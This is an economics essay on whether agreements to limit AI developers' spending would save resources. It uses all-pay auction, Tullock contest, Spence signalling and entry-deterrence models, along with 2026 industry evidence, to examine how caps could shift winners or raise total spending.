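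If the five leading developers all divide their computing as OpenAI does, and together use less than half of the world's supply, their research and training uses less than a quarter of that supply. This gives a rough upper limit for the share used for duplicated work, which must be smaller because somebody has to do the research once. A second attempt is also not always wasted, since it may succeed where the first failed.

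Bidding for scarce staff and chips is different because much of the money passes from buyer to seller without using up resources. If two developers competing for an engineer push the salary from $1 million to $3 million, the winner pays the engineer $2 million more for the same research. A limit on bidding would save the developers money at the engineer's expense, and the public would gain only if the bidding would otherwise draw the engineer away from more useful work. High chip prices also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, though not quickly.

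There is little evidence on how large this part is. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026) reports that Meta raised its planned 2026 spending by $10 billion in April, partly because components had become more expensive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies as racing to list their shares partly to secure chips, data centres and talent first. Staff and all other non-computing costs made up 30% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, so any premium for scarce researchers was a fraction of that.

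Some research benefits rivals as well as the company that paid for it. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. Followers read publications, hear rumours and study the leaders' models. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for them to reproduce it. They also train on the leaders' output. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose.

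If followers learn a lot this way, they should need fewer experiments and be able to spend more of their research budget on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

A developer also seems to earn money from a lead only briefly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Research results take roughly six months to reach open models, which would explain how a developer can profit from research that it cannot keep to itself for long. But customers also leave an old Claude model when Anthropic releases a better one, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how fast rivals catch up.

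### Business stealing and spillovers

Economists judge whether companies invest too much in research by comparing two effects. The first is business stealing, the part of a company's gain that it takes from rivals, which makes research worth more to the company than to society. The second is spillovers, the gains that others get from the research without paying the company, which make it worth less to the company than to society.

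Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a better model and earns $130 million from it, of which $60 million comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. Assume serving those customers costs nothing. Rivals learn something worth $10 million to them, and users get $50 million of benefit beyond what they pay.

| Whose gains count | Benefit, $ million | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
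| The developer's | 130 | +30 |
| All developers' | 130 − 60 + 10 = 80 | −20 |
| Developers' and users' | 80 + 50 = 130 | +30 |

The developer would go ahead with the project if it decided alone. If all the developers decided together, they would cancel it and save $20 million, but users would lose $50 million. Developers who make an agreement consider the business they take from one another and the ideas they pass to one another, but nothing in the agreement makes them consider the benefit to users.

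When a rival does more research, a company may lose sales to it and also pick up ideas from it. The two effects are hard to measure separately because the change in the company's profits combines them. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated them by measuring how close American companies were in technology, using the fields in which they patented, and in the market, using the industries in which they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, patented similar technology but sold mostly different products, while IBM and Apple were close in both.

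Using data from 1981 to 2001, they then looked at how a company fared when its neighbours did more research. Research by companies with similar technology raised its market value, patenting and productivity, while research by companies selling similar products lowered its market value. Since companies might all do more research when opportunities improve, the economists also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

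They estimate that an extra dollar of research has a private return of about 21% a year and a social return of about 55%. The private return includes business taken from rivals, while the social return excludes it and adds the spillovers. The spillovers were much larger than the business companies took from one another, so on average companies did too little research. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), by Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap, with a social return near 60% and a private return near 15%.

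Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers reached a similar conclusion from national totals in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). Roughly, if research costs 2.7% of national income each year and makes income grow 1.8% a year, and future income is discounted at 5%, each dollar of research returns (1.8/5)/0.027, or about $13. After allowing for delays and for the other investment that growth requires, they still found it hard to get the return below $4. But these figures are averages over all research, and the last dollar spent may return much less.

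These results put the burden of proof on anyone who says the public would lose nothing from a joint cut in AI research. How far they apply to frontier AI is uncertain. Frontier developers resemble IBM and Apple more than IBM and Intel, because they work on the same technology and sell to the same customers, so both effects are probably large. Spending has also more than tripled in two years, and another experiment could be worth much less than the historical average. The estimates don't cover data centres that run finished models, which are closer to factories than to research. They also don't count harm. If faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe, its social return could be negative however many ideas it spreads.

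### Waste, or cheaper and better AI

A forecast by Gartner, a research company, supports the view that much of the spending is speculative. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that data centres would need to bring in $8.5 trillion by 2030 to pay for themselves, and that Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion. If the forecast is right, investors will lose heavily. Society's loss may not match theirs, since a data centre that bankrupts its owner can still serve users, probably at a lower price. The waste is in chips that stand idle or go out of date before anyone needs them, and in power and labour that would have been more useful elsewhere.

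Debt can spread the losses to people who never chose to invest. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Developers have little reason to consider this risk to the public, which is an argument for slower growth in spending. But a sudden joint cut could itself trigger the losses. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

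On the other side, prices have fallen. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Access has also widened, and around a billion people use OpenAI's products. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate what users get beyond what they pay by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users, which is many times what those users were paying.

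That figure overstates how much users would lose from a joint cut, because the question was about losing AI altogether. Under most proposals for restraint, people would keep the models they have and wait longer for better ones. Suppose the annual benefit to users is growing by $50 billion a year. An agreement that delays progress by three months would then leave users about $12.5 billion a year worse off for as long as the delay and the growth continue. Whether that outweighs the savings depends on how much of the spending was duplicated and on what the agreement limits. A cap on research and training might free chips for inference, giving users more use of current models while they wait longer for new ones, whereas a cap on all data centres would restrict their use of current models as well as delaying new ones.

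We can't tell from revenue alone how much AI investment cancels out, as Anthropic's recent results show. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and then grew by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that period, because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive. Some of Anthropic's lost growth may therefore have gone to OpenAI, which would be business stealing. But the market was evidently also growing quickly, since Anthropic added more than $5 billion in revenue in three months, and a company that falls behind in a market of fixed size should lose revenue.

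When one developer's capacity changes for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a late grid connection, the effect on rivals and users would help show how much investment cancels out. If rivals pick up all the business the delayed developer loses, at the same prices and quality, the missing data centre was mostly a way to take customers. If total use falls or prices rise, users needed the capacity. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its filing should make it possible to compare the two companies' revenue quarter by quarter.

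Duplication in research is harder to observe, because the evidence is in developers' private experiment records. An independent auditor could compare those records without revealing them to rivals and report how often two developers had paid to learn the same thing. Until someone does this, the case for jointly cutting research to save money rests largely on a guess about how much research is duplicated.

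## How a spending limit can change the winner or raise total spending

A single ceiling for every company avoids the argument over baselines that comes with equal percentage cuts. According to figures OpenAI gave its investors, a limit of 1.5 gigawatts per company in 2025 would have cut OpenAI's capacity by 0.4 gigawatts and left Anthropic's unchanged. A limit like this can change who wins. It can even raise the rivals' total spending, because the weaker one has a better chance of winning than before and so spends more.

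### The all-pay auction

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, derived this result from an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender always wins and even the losers pay. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, spending slightly less than a rival only slightly reduces the chance of winning. Che and Gale were writing about lobbyists but thought their model also suited research contests.

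Suppose winning is worth 10 to the leader and 6 to the follower, perhaps because the leader has more customers to sell to. The follower would never spend more than 6, so the leader could spend just over 6, win for certain and net almost 4. But no fixed amount is stable. If the follower knew that the leader would spend 4, it would spend a little more and win. If it expected the leader to spend 6, it would spend nothing, and the leader could have won with far less. In equilibrium, the leader therefore picks an amount at random between 0 and 6, while the follower spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

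For prize values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the leader's chance of winning and the expected total spending are

$$1-\frac{v_2}{2v_1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v_2(v_1+v_2)}{2v_1}$$

In this example, the leader wins 70% of the time. Total spending averages 4.8, of which the leader spends 3 and the follower 1.8. Net of spending, the leader gains 4 on average and the follower gains nothing.

Now suppose nobody may spend more than 2.8. The leader can no longer deter the follower by threatening to outspend it. If both spend 2.8 they tie, and Che and Gale assume that a coin toss settles ties. Half a chance at a prize of 6 is worth 3 to the follower, which is more than the 2.8 it spends, so it spends up to the limit. The leader has to do the same or lose. Each wins half the time, and together they spend 5.6.

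| Limit | Leader wins | Total spending | Leader nets | Follower nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Limits between 3 and 6 change neither the odds of winning nor average total spending. Limits between 2.4 and 3 raise average total spending, and limits below 2.4 reduce it. Che and Gale note that a limit on research spending could raise the total and so bring an innovation forward, which would work against the aim of an agreement meant to slow AI down.

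A third rival can widen the range of limits that backfire. For example, a third rival that values the prize at 5.4 spends nothing without a limit, because only the two strongest compete. With a limit of 1.7, it joins in because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it. The three then spend a total of 5.1, whereas the first two alone would have spent 3.4 under the same limit.

These examples assume a limit that happens to be badly chosen for the particular rivals. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) considered a government that must choose a limit before it knows how much each rival values the prize. In their model, a tighter limit can still raise spending in a particular contest, but it always lowers average spending across all the contests that might arise. Their model is a closer match than Che and Gale's for an AI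 agreement meant to last through several changes of leader, but not for one negotiated around today's leader and follower.

### Which limits both rivals would sign

The follower in the example gains from any limit below 3. The leader gains only if its payoff under a limit of $m$, which is $v_1/2-m$, exceeds the $v_1-v_2$ that it nets without one. This requires

$$m < v_2-\frac{v_1}{2}$$

or a limit below 1 in this case. If the prize is worth more than twice as much to the leader as to the follower, the right-hand side is negative, and the leader prefers open competition even to a complete ban on spending.

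The leader may therefore reject a mild limit but accept a strict one. It loses its advantage as soon as the limit binds, and only a large saving makes up for that. This weakens the case for starting with a small cut and building on it. That approach worked in the repeated Tullock contest, where the rivals were equal and had no advantage to lose.

A payment from the follower could make some limits worthwhile for both sides. At a limit of 1.5, the leader nets 3.5 and the follower 1.5, for a total of 5, compared with 4 in open competition. Both would gain if the follower paid the leader between 0.5 and 1.5 to sign. At a limit between 2 and 3, their combined net is lower than in open competition, so no payment could make both better off.

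The agreement is even harder to sustain if the only penalty for breaking it is a return to open competition. Whatever the limit, a competitor can cheat by spending slightly more and win outright. By the same reasoning as in the repeated Tullock contest, the leader keeps to a limit of 0.8 only if it values the next round at least 96% as much as the current one. For a total ban, the threshold is 83%. Stricter limits are easier for the leader to keep, the reverse of the Tullock result, because it has more to lose if the agreement collapses.

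### If the highest spender only has better odds

Much of this changes in a Tullock contest, where each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang 2002) showed that a limit does not raise total spending there. With the same prize values of 10 and 6, the standard formulas give these results.

| Limit | Leader wins | Total spending | Leader nets | Follower nets |
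|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.91 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 57.7% | 3.46 | 3.77 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Total spending now falls each time the limit is tightened, but the leader still loses from mild limits. It gains only from limits below about 1.09, and from no limit at all if its prize is worth more than about 2.4 times the follower's. So the warning that leaders will reject mild limits holds even when the highest spender isn't certain to win, but the warning that a limit may raise total spending depends on that certainty.

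Recent models of AI races mostly avoid the all-or-nothing assumption. In the main example in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies share a prize according to how advanced each one's technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that the country in front is more likely to win but not certain to. Avoiding the all-or-nothing assumption seems right for a market where several developers have paying customers at once. It may be wrong for a race to a capability that lets whoever reaches it first shut out everyone else, and people who expect that kind of race have more reason to worry about Che and Gale's result.

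### Fines, and competition that moves elsewhere

Che and Gale also assume that nobody can exceed the limit, whatever they are willing to pay. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, objected that spenders can usually exceed real limits at extra cost. For example, the party that won Israel's 1999 election had raised $1.2 million illegally and was fined $3.2 million.

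Suppose a rival that exceeds the limit pays a fine that rises smoothly with the overspend, like a luxury tax on sports wages. Each rival then in effect chooses how much to pay in total, including the fine, and the one willing to pay more still wins. However strict the limit, the odds stay at 70% and the average total cost stays at 4.8, so the agreement doesn't save the rivals money. With a limit of 2.8 and a fine of 1 for every 1 of overspending, about 0.7 of the 4.8 goes on fines, and spending on the contest falls to about 4.1. This might be enough for an agreement meant to reduce danger, since money paid in fines isn't spent on training models.

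In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), Che and Gale accepted the point about fines and extended it to rivals who differ in how easily they raise money. They then gave two cases in which a soft limit does raise the total cost, one of which is a non-monetary penalty such as prison. A fine is cheaper for a rival that raises money easily, but a prison sentence is equally bad for both, so it reduces the stronger rival's advantage and intensifies the competition.

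The second case is displacement, in which competition shifts from a limited activity to one that the limit does not cover. Kaplan and Wettstein mention the University of Oregon, which kept to the strict rules on recruiting college athletes and spent $3 million on a football locker room. Che and Gale showed that displacement can raise total costs when the limit applies to the activity in which the leader has its advantage.

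Suppose two developers each value winning at 10, and the better model always wins. The leader has cheap chips and pays 0.6 for each point of quality, while the follower relies on clever algorithms and pays 1. Without a limit, the leader wins 70% of the time and the two spend an average of 6 between them. Now suppose a limit on computing means that chips can supply only the first 5 points. The leader can buy further points through better algorithms, but only at the follower's price of 1. By Che and Gale's formula, total spending rises to 8, the leader's chance of winning drops to 55%, and its net payoff falls from 4 to 2. The follower also spends more, and its average net payoff stays at zero. Because the leader's average spending on chips falls from 3 to 2.25, an inspector who counted only those chips would wrongly conclude that the limit had reduced spending.

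Some of that extra spending might only raise researchers' pay. But some of it would buy algorithmic progress, so capability would keep growing in a way that is harder to observe than the construction of data centres.

Kaplan and Wettstein's result also fails if whoever awards the prize has a favourite. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) models a politician who favours one of two lobbyists. Direct donations are limited, but the lobbyists can get round the limit through a less efficient loophole. The less favoured lobbyist has to give more to win, so a mild limit pushes only that lobbyist into the loophole. A strict limit pushes both into it and raises the favourite's costs proportionally more. Money can therefore have more influence over the decision under a complete ban on direct donations than under a moderate limit. If customers are reluctant to leave the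 AI model they already use, a moderate spending limit with costly ways round it would likewise mainly burden the challenger.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from Brazilian towns

Real people respond less strongly to a limit than the rivals in Che and Gale's model. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022), 240 participants in Bonn played all-pay auctions in which winning was worth 180 to one side and 60 to the other. In theory, a limit of 29 would raise the pair's average combined spending from 40 to 58.

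| | No effective limit | Limit of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side spends | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| Weaker side spends | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| Together | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Stronger side nets | 106.9 | 91.0 |
| Weaker side nets | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The limit encouraged the weaker side, as predicted, but the two effects cancelled out, partly because weaker players still spent nothing about a fifth of the time, even though spending up to the limit would have earned them more on average. The stronger side lost money, so it would have had good reason to refuse the limit, and the weaker side had almost nothing to gain from it.

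In 2015, after a corruption scandal, Brazil's Congress limited spending in mayoral elections. Candidates could spend R$100,000 or 70% of the highest amount anyone had spent in the town's previous race, whichever was greater. Separate adjustments for inflation then left otherwise similar towns on either side of the threshold between the two rules with limits about 25% apart. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) compared these towns in *Money and Politics* to test the effect of a stricter limit.

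Where the limit was stricter, the top spender in a race spent about R$85,000 on average instead of R$95,000, but total spending was not significantly different. About 9% more candidates ran. Sitting mayors were 11 percentage points less likely to win re-election, partly because they had been using the looser limit and most of their challengers had not. Candidates under the stricter limit were also more likely to campaign on Facebook, a small case of displacement. In a simulation that halved the limit from R$100,000 to R$50,000, the average mayor's vote share fell by 6 points, but by only 3 points if no new candidates could enter.

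So a common limit did change who won, and new entrants spent much of what the other candidates saved. How far this applies to AI depends on whether anyone is waiting to enter. Many people in a town could run for mayor on R$100,000, but few companies could train a frontier model even if the leaders stopped advancing. The makers of open-weight models, who are some months behind, are plausible entrants. Although the stricter limits increased competition, the 2022 version of the Brazilian study found no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

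### A computing limit between unequal developers

If two developers have the same computing power, something else decides whose model is better. In an all-pay auction, a tie-breaking rule decides who wins when bids are equal. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) replaces Che and Gale's coin toss with a rule that can favour either side, which completely changes the results for a limit of 2.8.

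| At equal spending | Leader wins | Total spending | Leader nets | Follower nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides | 50% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| The leader wins | 93% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0 |
| The follower wins | 7% | 3.1 | 0 | 3.2 |

A leader with better algorithms or data as well as a bigger budget should welcome a limit on computing, because the follower can no longer make up the difference by buying more chips. A leader that is ahead only because it has more chips should oppose the limit. Otsubo (2012) found the first pattern in an election experiment, where tighter spending limits entrenched the incumbent when it won ties.

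Algorithms can also matter by making each chip count for more. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, analysed a candidate who starts ahead and a challenger who may get more out of each dollar. If the challenger is no more effective, any binding limit helps the incumbent, however small the head start, because the challenger has to outspend the incumbent to win and the limit forbids it. If the challenger is more effective, who benefits depends on how tight the limit is. If the incumbent's head start is worth 1 and each unit the challenger spends counts for 1.5, a limit of 2.8 lets the challenger reach 4.2 and the incumbent 3.8, while a limit of 1.5 lets them reach 2.25 and 2.5. They are level at a limit of 2. A follower with more efficient algorithms should therefore favour a moderate limit on computing and resist a severe one, which is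 roughly the opposite of what suited the leader in Che and Gale's example.

An advantage in staff probably works like an advantage in algorithms. Any rule that makes chips matter less helps the developer with the best researchers, at least until its rivals use the money they save to hire those researchers away.

Differences in cash have a different effect, because a developer short of cash already faces a limit. If the follower in the first example can raise only 2, the leader can spend slightly more than that and net almost 8. A common limit of 2 doesn't restrict the follower any further, but it stops the leader from outbidding the follower, so the leader nets 3 and the follower 1. Rich developers therefore have the most to lose from a common limit. These figures are rough, because contests between rivals with limited budgets may have no equilibrium, as *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with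 Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) shows.

### Freezing present positions

An agreement might instead hold each developer to its present level of spending, which favors the leader in an all-pay auction. Suppose the leader may spend no more than its previous average of 3, and the follower no more than its average of 1.8. The follower used to win 30% of the time because it sometimes spent more than the leader. Under these limits, the leader can always spend just over 1.8, and its chance of winning rises from 70% to about 97%. In the raffle version, each side already spends a fixed amount, so a freeze at those amounts changes nothing.

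*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a formula that covers the cases in between. If both countries pause, the one in front wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. A lead equal to the uncertainty gives it a 73% chance, and a lead three times as large gives it 95%. A follower that thinks luck still matters a great deal gives up less by accepting a freeze than one that thinks the present order will decide the outcome.

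A leader also has some protection if the follower cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the leader has time to respond while the follower catches up. A follower that relies little on the leader's ideas can catch up faster, so a freeze is riskier for a leader whose rival does its own research than for one whose rival mostly copies.

Negotiators who want to avoid entrenching the leader could give the follower a looser limit, but this can raise total spending if the highest spender is certain to win. Hart's *Allocation Games with Caps* analyzes unequal limits, and Szech notes that a looser limit works much like winning ties. If the leader is limited to just under 6 and the follower has no limit, the follower wins 70% of the time, total spending rises from 4.8 to about 7.2, and both net almost nothing. In the raffle version, a limit on the leader alone lowers total spending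 whenever the leader would otherwise have spent more than the limit.

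## When spending is also a signal of strength

In the examples so far, everyone knew which rival was stronger, but investors and customers often can't tell. A developer with a promising model in training will find it hard to prove, because a developer with a poor one would make the same claims. People may believe it if it orders a data centre that a weaker company could not afford. Such spending is a costly signal, which conveys hidden strength because it is too expensive for a weaker party to copy. An agreement to spend less removes this way of proving strength, so the strongest developer may refuse to sign even if most of the spending is wasteful.

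### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains the idea with job applicants. Weak applicants produce 1 for an employer and strong ones produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example teaches them nothing useful. An amount $y$ of education costs a weak applicant $y$ and a strong one $y/2$, perhaps because strong applicants find studying easier.

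Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to the rest. A weak applicant gets 1 without studying and $2-y^*$ by studying, so gains nothing by studying if $y^*$ is 1 or more. A strong applicant who studies gets $2-y^*/2$, which is more than 1 if $y^*$ is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types, and employers find that educated applicants do produce more.

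The lowest requirement that separates strong applicants from weak ones is 1, which leaves the strong applicant with 1.5. A requirement of 1.8 would leave 1.1 and give employers no more information. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), John Riley showed that only the outcome with the lowest such requirement survives once employers experiment with wages. If other employers require 1.8, one that requires 1.2 can attract the strong applicants, and weak applicants still won't find it worthwhile to qualify.

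Now suppose a rule bans education. Employers then pay everyone the average, which is $2-q$ if a share $q$ of applicants is weak. The table compares this outcome with the one under the cheapest signal.

| Share who are weak | Pay under a ban | Change for the strong | Change for the weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The weak always gain from a ban, but the strong gain only if fewer than half of the applicants are weak. Otherwise, their pay falls by more than the 0.5 they save on education. With 80% weak, the ban still leaves applicants better off by 0.1 on average, but the strong would block it if they could.

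In the all-pay auction, the follower could sometimes pay the leader to accept a limit. Such a payment is harder to arrange when spending also signals strength. The weak gain enough from a ban to compensate the strong, but the payments require knowing who is strong, and under a ban everyone would claim to be strong.

The strong are also more likely to oppose a ban when signalling costs them little. If it costs them a fraction $r$ of what it costs the weak, they net $2-r$ by signalling and welcome a ban only if $q$ is below $r$. A developer that can raise money at a tenth of its weaker rivals' cost would oppose a ban unless fewer than 10% of developers were weak.

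Even applicants who like the ban have a reason to break it. If 20% of applicants are weak, everyone earns 1.8 under the ban. A strong applicant could acquire 0.3 of education at a cost of 0.15. A weak applicant would not copy this, because they would pay 0.3 to raise their wage by 0.2. An employer that works this out will pay the educated applicant 2, which leaves them 1.85 after the cost of education. But once all the strong applicants do this, employers know that the rest are weak and pay them only 1. Weak applicants then gain by buying 0.3 of education too, and the amount needed to signal strength climbs back towards 1. A ban on signalling therefore needs enforcement against small, visible breaches, even if every applicant voted for it.

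Spence also described outcomes in which everyone acquires a signal that conveys no information. Suppose employers assume that anyone without education is weak. If 20% of applicants are weak, employers can demand an education level of up to 0.8, and every applicant will acquire it to avoid being taken for weak. Since all the applicants look the same, employers pay them the average of 1.8. Both the strong and the weak would vote for a ban. AI developers would be in this position if each kept announcing larger data centres mainly because the one that stopped would look weak. It should then be relatively easy to persuade the leader to accept a joint limit.

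### The rat race

In Spence's model education is pure waste, whereas data centres are useful. George Akerlof's *The economics of caste and of the rat race* (2009), first published in 1976, is about indicators, the easily observed characteristics by which people judge one another. One example is the speed of a factory's conveyor belt, which indicates the workers' ability. Able workers may accept a faster belt than they would like so that employers don't mistake them for less able workers. The faster belt increases output, but not by enough to justify the strain on the workers.

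Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found evidence of a rat race at two large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates who are inclined to work very hard, and they judge this partly by billable hours. Associates respond by working too many hours. Suppose a keen associate would choose 50 hours a week if the partners knew how keen she was, but a less keen colleague would work up to 60 to become a partner. The keen associate then has to work more than 60 to set herself apart. A limit of 50 hours would save her from working the extra hours, but the partners could no longer tell the two apart.

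How much that matters depends on what people do with the information. In Spence's first example, the information only shifts pay from the weak to the strong. *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, by Spence (1981), adds a case in which it also raises output by putting people in the right jobs. Suppose half the applicants are weak, and anyone in the wrong job produces nothing. Without a signal, an employer does best by putting everyone in the harder job, where the strong produce 2 and the weak nothing, an average of 1. With the signal, the weak go to the easier job and produce 1, so average output is 1.5, or 1.25 after the cost of education. Investors choosing between developers have a similar problem. If announced spending steers their money to the developers that can use it best, a limit makes that money less productive, and this loss has to be set against the savings.

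### Taxing a signal instead of banning it

When education is taxed, strong applicants need less of it to distinguish themselves from weak ones. A tax of 1 per unit doubles the cost of education for a weak applicant, so a requirement of 0.5 is enough to deter weak applicants. A strong applicant who meets it spends 0.25 on studying and 0.5 on tax. Employers learn as much as they did before, but applicants waste half as much on studying.

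If the government shares the tax revenue equally among all applicants, everyone ends up halfway between free signalling and a ban. When 80% of applicants are weak, strong applicants net 1.35, compared with 1.5 under free signalling and 1.2 under a ban. They lose less from the tax than from a ban, but in this example they oppose both in exactly the same cases.

The wider literature offers only slightly more support for a tax that everyone would accept. Ireland (1994), in *On Limiting the Market for Status Signals*, found that when people compete wastefully for status, a tax can make everybody better off. But *Signalling, Social Status and Labor Income Taxes* finds that when status depends on rank, an income tax can do this only if incomes are not too unequal, and AI developers' resources are very unequal.

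A tax may also make the signal less clear. Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto (2023), in *Taxes and the Division of Social Status*, compare a school that makes everyone wear a uniform with one that lets pupils opt out for a fee. The uniform hides who is rich, while the fee lets rich pupils keep showing off, though less than before, and pays for tutoring or materials for everyone. In their formal model, onlookers notice only some of what a rich person buys. A tax makes the rich buy fewer showy things, so onlookers are more often unsure who is rich.

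AI developers could imitate the opt-out fee by paying a levy on each new data centre into a fund for safety research. The strongest could still show that they can afford to build, and some of the money developers now spend to outbuild one another would go to the fund.

### What a data centre proves

A data centre shows that its owner has money or can borrow it, but investors also want to know whether the owner will have better models than its rivals. Spence points out that a signal can reveal one ability and not another, because it reveals an ability only if sending it is easier for people who have that ability. Alphabet can draw on its advertising profits however good its models are, so its spending is better evidence of wealth than of research talent. A developer without another business has to persuade lenders, who may have seen its accounts and its unreleased models. Its orders could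 therefore be more informative, provided they are binding. A weak company could announce a plan and quietly drop it, whereas Anthropic largely can't cancel its orders.

Recruits and customers probably value computing power more for its use than as a signal of strength. Researchers need it for their experiments, and businesses want a supplier with enough capacity to serve them. A record training run signals strength only until the model comes out and people can test it.

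If investors saw higher spending as a sign of a company's strength, its share price would tend to rise when it announced more spending. The reactions in 2026 were mixed. According to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026), Amazon's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading in February when it published its spending forecast, and Alphabet's fell about 8% during the day before steadying. Meta's rose by as much as 10%, although it had nearly doubled its spending plans, as Alphabet had. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet raised its plans again in July and its shares fell more than 7%, their worst day in over a year.

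These few price movements are weak evidence, because each company released other financial news at the same time. Amazon reported mixed earnings in February. In July, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it went public in 2004, meaning that it had spent more cash than its business brought in. The falls also don't show that investors would have rewarded a cut. LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* warns that spending too little could signal less confidence in AI. If that is right, these companies may be close to the outcome in which every company pays for a signal that doesn't set it apart. A simpler explanation for much of the spending is that customers want more AI capacity than the companies have, as S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports.

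It is also hard to tell whether rivals respond to one another's announcements. The largest technology companies publish their results within about a week of each other, so similar increases in spending may reflect the same customer demand. OpenAI told investors about its lead over Anthropic in computing power, evidently thinking it would impress them, but that doesn't show that Anthropic ordered more as a result. An unexpected change in one company's plans between earnings seasons would be a better test.

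Strong developers would have less reason to oppose a limit if they could prove their strength more cheaply. Spence's 1981 paper discusses contracts that pay people less at first and more later if they turn out to be productive. Strong applicants can confidently accept such a contract, and weak ones gain nothing by pretending to be strong. Investors could similarly make part of their funding depend on a model's revenue or its results in independent tests.

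### Capacity that keeps a rival out

Building early can discourage a competitor even if everyone knows how strong the builder is. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) analyses an established company that invests before a possible rival decides whether to enter the market.

Suppose the price of a service is 18 minus the total number of units on sale. Each unit of capacity costs 6 to build and nothing to run. A company sure of having the market to itself would build 6 units and earn 36. But if a rival can enter, the rival will build 3 units and earn 9 before paying its set-up cost, and the established company will earn only 18. If the set-up cost is 7, the rival will enter. If the established company builds 7 units instead, the rival can earn at most 6.25, which is less than its set-up cost, so it stays out and the established company earns 35.

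The extra unit keeps the rival out because the established company has already paid for it and would keep using it if the rival entered. If the company built more than 8 units, it would earn more after entry by leaving some idle than by driving the price down further, and the rival can work this out. A rival with a set-up cost below 4 therefore enters however much the company builds. The University of Ferrara's slides on Dixit's model, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, add a case in which the company could keep the rival out but earns more by letting it in.

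In the example, the established company builds extra capacity to keep its rival out, but customers still pay more when this works (11) than when the rival enters (9). If an agreement limited each company to 6 units, the rival would enter and total capacity would rise from 7 to 9. Customers would benefit from the lower price, but an agreement meant to slow AI down would have added capacity and another developer.

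Data centres fit this model only partly. Chips go out of date within a few years, so their owner has to keep buying new ones to maintain the threat. The owner can also rent them out, possibly to the entrant, so buying them doesn't commit the owner to competing harder. And as long as demand exceeds supply, an entrant can sell whatever capacity it builds.

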